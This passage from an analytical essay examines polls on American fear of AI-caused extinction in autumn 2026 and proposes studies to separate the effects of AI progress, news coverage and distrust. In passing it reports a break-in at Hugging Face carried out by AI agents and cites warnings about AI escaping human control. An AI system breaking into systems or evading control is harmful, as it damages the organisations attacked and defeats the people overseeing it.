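The first national poll began five days after the resignation and one day after Amodei's essay. Others followed through September and into October:

| Poll | Interviews | Adults | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
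| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's effect on society | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published in October | Not given | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The Politico result can look alarming or fairly calm. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that 17 percent of people thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. An editor could truthfully report that 63 percent see at least a moderate risk, that 37 percent see at least a significant one, or that only 17 percent think destruction almost certain. None of these figures supports the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore,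 2026). People who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified, and a single poll cannot show the change in feeling that "now" implies.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38 percent were very concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, from a partisan Lebanese outlet, gives the interview dates and a margin of error of 3.5 points. The 73 percent total is far above the 45 percent YouGov recorded in spring, but the questions differ. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI will end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with.

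The same opinion could count as alarm in one poll but not in another. A woman who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will end humanity might tell Politico that the risk is moderate and Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. She would probably not have told Jain's pollsters in early June that extinction was likely, as 27 percent of voters did, and she might not have called the risk high in October. Comparing the June figure with Quinnipiac's would make it look as if tens of millions of people like her had become frightened over the summer.

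Large majorities also wanted tighter control of AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 80 percent of respondents to an Associated Press-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September called it extremely or very important for the country to keep AI under human control. Few people would disagree with that in any month, so the figure is weak evidence of how afraid people were. The politicians who had reacted so quickly had not won much confidence. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

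### Whether concern rose

Most of these questions had not been asked before, so a high result might reflect a sudden jump or an opinion people had held for years. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety was already citing a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

Reuters/Ipsos did repeat a question. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a reprint of the Reuters report, says the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's had the same margin, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. If opinion had not moved at all, chance would produce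 a difference of at least 3 points, up or down, about one time in six.

The figure is the highest since March, which adds little evidence that public opinion has changed. Even if opinion stayed the same, the latest of seven polls asking the same question would be the highest about one time in seven.

Quinnipiac's repeated question had a better-documented baseline. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, in a poll of 1,397 people with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In September, 53 percent said so. The change is a fall of 2 points with a margin of error of 4.8, so any rise was about 3 points at most. The break-in, the worst of the data-centre dispute, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. The figure had risen by 11 points in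 the year before March, when none of this had happened except the start of the backlash.

This counts against the idea that September frightened the public about AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about fear of extinction. Someone could expect AI to do them more good than harm and still have started to worry that it will cause human extinction. To detect such a change, a pollster would have had to ask about extinction in the same words shortly before and shortly after 8 September. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives come from a repeated extinction question, but they compare 2026 with 2023, so they can't isolate a change in one month.

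YouGov did report growing concern about AI more generally. It published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) after a poll on 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published the same month, refers to that week's warnings. Concern may well have risen in both countries, but either headline would be accurate whether it had risen since August or only since last year.

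In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which helps put an upper limit on how much the news changed opinion. If all of the 3-point rise in negative opinion was real and came from those people, the news turned a net 4 or so in every 100 of them against AI. Even if the true rise was 7 points, the figure would be only about 10 in 100. Some of them already had a negative opinion, so the rise would not include them even if they became more worried. Still, these effects are small for news that so many people said they had followed.

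A poll's publication date can also mislead. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), published on 20 October, reports that AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, so they don't reflect the September alarm. Frequent AI users in that survey worried about it less, whereas frequent users in YouGov's April 2023 poll were more worried about extinction than people who never used it. The two polls asked about different fears, and frequent users are probably a different group of people now than in 2023.

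It is equally hard to tell whether any increase lasted. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The most comparable September figure is the 37 percent who told Politico that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. The two figures are close enough to suggest that concern did not fall sharply within weeks, but the difference in wording could hide a real change in either direction.

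### The complaint about the coverage

The technology journalist Karl Bode thought the press had behaved disgracefully. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he called the extinction claim "completely unsubstantiated" and said ad-funded outlets spread it because it attracted readers. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he added that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had offered no evidence. He thought the alarm helped the industry by exaggerating what AI can do, preparing the way for laws that protect the largest companies, and distracting people from corruption and from regulators that no longer function. Gary Marcus had a narrower complaint. He thought a popular retelling had embellished the Hugging Face break-in.

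Bode is right that a resignation is not evidence about what AI will do. Coxon and Hubinger reported beliefs, and a 10 percent chance of extinction is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Journalists who treated the resignation as a revelation could have pointed out that Hinton had said much the same three years earlier.

But Bode also argues against a claim Coxon does not seem to have made, repeatedly describing the warning as a claim that software is about to become sentient or gain human-level awareness. The passages from Coxon's thread in The Free Press Journal are about self-improving systems that could breach almost any security. The usual argument for extinction requires only that an AI be capable and pursue the wrong goal, not that it be aware of anything. Bode accepts part of the more limited claim, since he says automated hacking has taken a frightening turn and that this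 is a large part of what alarmed the researchers.

Both sides described Coxon's career in the way that suited them. He had been at Anthropic for four months, as Bode says, but had worked at the two companies for three years in total. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under a headline that placed all three years at "the lab", which made him sound like an Anthropic veteran.

The charge that the alarm was good for business looks weaker given what OpenAI did next. By early October, according to Pointer, it had cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns and postponed selling shares to the public. It may have had other reasons for both decisions, but neither suggests that the alarm had helped its business. Critics also contradicted each other about who was meant to benefit. Thayer accused the people behind Coxon's post of wanting to regulate the AI industry "into oblivion",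 while Bode accused the industry of using it for protection. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing.

The polls offer a partial test of Bode's charge that doom crowded out real harms. After a month of headlines about extinction, Americans in the October poll still ranked it below every other danger on the list. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of extinction, while 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people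 would use it to do so. These results agree with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction did not consistently make readers less concerned about immediate harms. Bode could still be right about editors and lawmakers, who have limited time even if the public can worry about many dangers at once.

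## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

All three explanations can account for a rise in fear after 2022. They differ more in what they predict for unusual situations, such as a large advance in AI that newspapers hardly mention:

| Test | AI's progress and failures | Stories | Distrust and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances and coverage at different times | Concern rises after the advance | Concern rises after the coverage | Concern rises when trust in AI companies or the government falls |
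| Specialists and the public | Specialists become more worried first | The public can become more worried while specialists don't | Politics and trust matter more than expertise |
| Experience of AI | People who use it for difficult work worry most | People who see the most alarming coverage worry most | People who trust AI companies least worry most |
| Countries with the same AI systems | Concern changes by similar amounts | Concern rises most where coverage is most alarming | Concern rises most where trust falls most |
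| Randomly assigned information | Test results alone raise concern | A frightening story alone raises concern | News of a company's misconduct raises concern most |

If AI's progress drives public fear, but people learn of that progress from insiders and news reports, then an advance that nobody reports would worry specialists but not the public. So public calm after such an advance is evidence only against the versions of the capability view in which people respond to test scores or to the AI they can use themselves.

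### Quiet advances and a loud book

Late in 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. This was a large advance, but many people outside the field missed it. If concern responded directly to capability, it should have risen over the following months. YouGov's figure for extinction concern hardly changed between December 2024 and March 2025. It had risen by June, possibly as a delayed response, but many other things could have caused the rise in that half year.

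There was also plenty of AI news that winter. In January 2025, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines around the world, mostly about competition with the United States and falling share prices. Someone could have read dozens of those articles without seeing any mention of extinction.

The opposite case is September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book drew attention to extinction without an accompanying advance in AI, although GPT-5 had come out only a month earlier. In October, Yahoo News and YouGov polled 1,770 American adults. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

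YouGov had found 44 percent on a similar question in April 2023. The two polls were thirty months apart, so the rise could have happened before the book came out. YouGov's repeated question about concern allows a comparison over a shorter period, and that figure rose only 2 points between June 2025 and the following spring. If the book frightened many people, most of them had calmed down within about six months.

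Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, also suggests that the book had little effect. It says the people who predict catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until that summer's incidents and warnings. This is some evidence against the stories view, because if stories drive public fear, a vivid and well-publicised argument for doom should have been enough to raise it. But the article gives a journalist's impression of the debate, and unprompted awareness was rising while that side was supposedly losing.

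A better test would compare weekly polls with weekly counts of searches and news articles about extinction. Extending Trippenbach and colleagues' record of searches for "AI extinction" through the autumn of 2025 would show whether the book at least made people curious.

### Specialists and the public

AI researchers read technical papers and try out new models, so they learn of progress before most people do. If progress causes the fear, their worry should rise before the public's. Testing this requires separating beliefs about when very advanced AI will arrive from beliefs about how likely it is to end in extinction, although the two often appear together in headlines. A researcher could see new results, expect very advanced AI twenty years sooner, and still think the outcome will be fine.

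AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the research group's surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers were asked when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest results, gives the answers as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042. The date moved only two years closer between 2016 and 2022, then 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pew's measure of public worry about AI also jumped between 2022 and 2023. With only one survey a year, we can't tell whether researchers or the public moved first.

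The next interval is more informative, because researchers and the public moved in opposite directions. AI Impacts ran its 2024 survey in December, the month when YouGov finished a poll of its own:

| Measure | 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' date for a 50% chance of such machines | 2047 | 2042 |
| Researchers' chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
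| Researchers' chance of the same, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| US public concerned about AI ending humanity | 43% | 36% |

On the capability view, specialists noticed AI's progress in 2024 while the public was losing interest, and the public caught up in 2025. People can't have learned of the change from the survey, because AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

However, the change in researchers' extinction estimates may be smaller than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their answers. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5 percent and 49 say 10 percent, the median is 5 percent. If two of them then switch from 5 to 10, the median doubles while the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In the surveys, the mean rose by about 2 points. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in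 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the figure was 51 percent across three wordings combined. Researchers therefore seem to have become somewhat more worried, but their expected dates changed more clearly than their estimates of extinction.

The dates also depend on wording. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. Only about a tenth of the researchers it invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences that supplied the names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic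 about the field's potential. As with polls of the public, the trend is still informative if these biases stay about the same.

In a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them how much AI would matter by 2040. They answered on a scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average forecast rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

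The public's forecasts changed least, as the capability view predicts. But superforecasters, who are mostly not AI specialists, changed theirs more than the experts did, perhaps because they had started lower. The question was about AI's importance, not its danger, so someone might raise their forecast because they expect AI to cure cancer.

Even specialists can be slow to recognise progress. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best AI model of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

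Whether specialists or the public give higher odds of an AI disaster depends on the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of the chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. For human extinction, the order seems to reverse. In 2023 the median American surveyed by Rethink Priorities gave extinction a 15 percent chance, while the median researcher gave 5 percent on a broader question that included permanent disempowerment.

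A German study found the same reversal within a single questionnaire. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public about 71 things AI might do or cause within ten years. The experts generally thought these developments more likely than the public did, but the public gave higher likelihood ratings to "AI will destroy humanity" and to AI escaping human control. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts would have rated each one.

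People who expect less AI progress than experts do, but think extinction is more likely, probably did not become afraid by following AI's progress. This favours the stories view, since extinction is the outcome that films and headlines have made familiar. A defender of the capability view can reply that people who choose a career in AI are likely to be comfortable with it, which would lower experts' estimates of the risk whatever the actual risk is. Whether experts' estimates rise or fall over time is therefore better evidence than how high they are.

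The Forecasting Research Institute's results also show how progress could raise such estimates without any influence from stories. The institute asked experts for the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If those are the only two possibilities, an expert who holds these estimates and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 50 percent should raise the overall estimate from 3.6 to 6 percent.

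But people who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree enormously about the danger. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The worried side, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses coloured by what people desire, and she has written that the wide differences between them suggest they reveal little about the world. Her objection is a good reason not to treat a forecast as a measurement of danger. It matters less here, where the question is what changes people's minds, because even a guess shows what the guesser believes.

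The break-in at Hugging Face came a month after the institute had finished surveying experts about catastrophe. If incidents change informed opinion, the same experts should give higher figures now. Some individuals already have. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. But reporters seek out people who have become more worried, so only a repeat of the survey would show whether experts in general have changed their views.

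### Whether experience makes people more worried

If people fear AI because they have seen what it can do, those who know it best should worry most. Brauner and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. In one, people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT thought AI riskier. Others found that more educated people and those more familiar with AI trust it more and see less risk in it. The American polls are also inconsistent on whether frequent users worry more.

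In October 2025 the organisation Clearer Thinking asked 403 US adults how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that twelve personal traits together explained only 8 percent of the variation in people's average concern. The traits included age, education, income, politics and how much people thought they knew about AI. Knowing all twelve traits would reduce the typical error in guessing someone's concern by about 4 percent. Some of the 8 percent could be chance, since twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3 percent in a sample of this size.

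Self-rated knowledge had no detectable relationship with concern. This counts against a simple version of the capability view, in which people become more afraid as they learn more. However, only ten participants called themselves experts, and people who rate their own knowledge highly may just be confident. The result also combines 16 problems, many of which have nothing to do with human survival, and superintelligence came thirteenth among them.

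The 8 percent figure does not rule out any of the three explanations, because the model did not include the causes they propose, which are how much alarming news people had seen, what work they did with AI and whether they trusted its makers. The study did find that the 16 worries tend to go together, so someone worried about plagiarism is usually worried about superintelligence too. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A general distrust of AI would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to worry or a habit of choosing high numbers in surveys. Conservatives and progressives in this sample were about equally concerned overall, whereas they differed in YouGov's polls on extinction.

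An experiment could give a random half of a group free access to a powerful AI agent for two months, and ask everyone before and after how worried they are about extinction. Access has to be random because people who choose to use AI may already differ in their fears from those who don't. If seeing AI's abilities frightens people, worry should rise more among those with access. They would need to use the agent for hard tasks, since easy ones like writing a polite letter no longer show much of AI's progress.

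### Comparing countries

Companies release most AI models in many countries at once, so the technology alone can't easily explain why fear rises in one country and not in another. Coverage and trust differ much more between countries. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021, that found mostly worry and futuristic expectations in developed countries and more enthusiasm in developing ones, which included Nigeria. Allaham and colleagues later found that existential risk made up a smaller share of articles on AI harms in African newspapers than in newspapers from any other region. The stories view would predict this pattern.

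But rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides their news coverage. Someone in a country with too few doctors might reasonably expect more from a medical chatbot. The survey also predates ChatGPT and was about AI in general, while the articles date from 2022 to 2024. Brauner and colleagues cite a more recent cross-cultural study in which individual differences mattered more than country. If that is also true of fear of extinction, national averages may hide most of the relevant differences between people.

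A convincing comparison between countries would look at changes in concern instead of levels, because people in some countries agree with survey questions more readily than people in others. Suppose alarming coverage doubles in one country, where concern rises from 40 to 46 percent, and stays the same in another, where concern rises from 30 to 32 percent. The 10-point gap at the start might come from translation or politeness, and subtracting each country's starting level removes it. Concern rose 4 points more where coverage doubled, which estimates the effect of the added coverage, provided concern would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries.

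September 2026 would have been a good time for such a test if pollsters had asked the same extinction question in several countries in August and October. But it might have been hard to find a country without the coverage. Hungarian, Greek and Irish outlets all carried the warnings, as did SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about video interviews in which AI researchers gave their odds of extinction. So researchers would have to compare countries that had more coverage with countries that had less, which takes larger samples.

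### Giving people different information

An experiment can separate the effect of progress from the effect of stories by assigning people at random to four groups. One group reads a plain description of recent test results, such as the length of task AI can now complete. Another reads a frightening story about AI with no information about its present abilities. A third reads both, and a fourth reads something unrelated. Everyone answers the same question about extinction immediately afterwards and again a month later, so that researchers can see whether any effect lasts.

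The group that reads both would be the most interesting. Suppose concern is 40 percent in the unrelated group, 42 percent after the test results, 44 percent after the story and 55 percent after both. If the effects simply added up, the last figure would be 46 percent. The extra 9 points would mean that a story frightens people much more once they know what AI can do, so it would make little sense to ask which is the real cause.

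Existing experiments each cover part of this design. Hoes and Gilardi showed people frightening headlines but had no group that read about AI's capabilities and no follow-up. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the day of the talk. Newcomers left more worried and more confident in their estimates. The added confidence might make the worry last longer, but nobody has tested this.

The Clearer Thinking study also included an experiment. About half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence closed by mentioning the possible end of all life on Earth. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that more information doesn't meaningfully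 increase concern.

The study had about 200 people in each group, too few to support such a firm conclusion. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to 0.32 points, and the top of that range exceeds the 0.28 points Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same width. Both groups had also read a short definition, and the definition of superintelligence already mentioned harm to humanity, so the experiment measured the effect of extra detail rather than of hearing about the danger at all.

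Even the full four-group experiment would show only what can frighten people. Finding out what caused the public's fear would require combining its results with records of what people saw.

### A study that could decide

The most useful study would ask the same people the same question about extinction every month for several years. Each survey would begin with an open question about what might cause extinction, so that later questions don't prompt people to name AI. It would also record how people use AI, where they get news and how far they trust AI companies. Some participants should be new each month, because people who repeatedly answer questions about AI may start to think about it more.

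The researchers would record capability and coverage separately. For capability, they would note the best test scores and the dates when each new model was built, announced and released to the public. For coverage, they would count the articles, podcasts and videos that mention extinction, and note what prompted each one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is already close to this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its early results. Each month the panel collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to continue it for three years. But the topics change from month to month, and the first repeat of a question came after nine months. Adding one fixed question about extinction and a count of news coverage would cost little compared with setting up a new panel.

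The study must be large enough to notice a plausible change. Suppose concern rises from 30 to 35 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each wave questions different people, the number needed per wave is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

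Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, with average *p̄*. The number 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real change. With shares of 0.30 and 0.35, the top of the fraction is (1.298 + 0.557)², or about 3.44, and the bottom is 0.0025. The study therefore needs about 1,380 people in each wave.

The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys have 300 people per wave. At that size, concern would have to rise by about 11 points, from 30 to 41 percent, to have the same chance of being detected. The surveys would miss a true rise of 7 or 8 points about half the time.

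Asking the same people again reduces the number needed, because lasting differences between individuals cancel out. If the correlation between people's answers in the two waves were 0.6, about 550 people would be enough to detect the 5-point rise. Detecting that concern rose 5 points more among liberals than among conservatives would take many more people, roughly 2,750 from each group in every wave if each wave used a separate sample. The institute's sample of 1,400 members of the public could show a change in the average but would probably miss a political difference of that size.

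Frequent polling also produces false alarms. Twelve independent comparisons a year, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a change that didn't happen, would give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers should therefore write down in advance which kinds of events they will examine and how soon they expect an effect.

### Coverage caused by incidents

The hardest part of the analysis is deciding how to treat news coverage of real incidents. Suppose a break-in by AI agents leads to 200 more articles mentioning extinction, and every 100 such articles raise concern by 1.5 points. The break-in then raises concern by 3 points, entirely through the news. An analyst who compares months with equal coverage would remove this effect, find concern no higher in months with a break-in, and might wrongly conclude that AI's failures don't frighten people.

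Coverage caused by an incident is therefore a mediator, and an analyst estimating the whole effect of incidents should not control for coverage. Ignoring the incidents would be the opposite mistake, because it would attribute all 3 points to newspapers even if they had printed nothing unusual until the break-in.

To measure the effect of stories alone, researchers need coverage that no recent advance or incident caused, such as articles about a new film, a book or an anniversary. If 100 of those articles also raise concern by 1.5 points, stories can frighten people on their own. If they raise it by only 0.3 points, most of the other articles' effect came from the break-in they reported. Some coverage will be difficult to classify. Jacob Coxon's resignation was a warning from an insider, but he cited the Hugging Face attack, so the articles about him were partly a result of that attack. The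 researchers should decide how to classify such cases before they look at the polls.

Distrust of AI companies may increase both the coverage and the concern. People who are angry about a data centre may click on more articles about AI doom, which encourages editors to publish more of them, and may also tell pollsters that they fear extinction. Coverage and concern would then rise together even if the articles changed nobody's mind. To allow for this, the analyst should compare people who trusted the companies equally before the coverage began. This requires asking the panel about trust every month, including months with little coverage.
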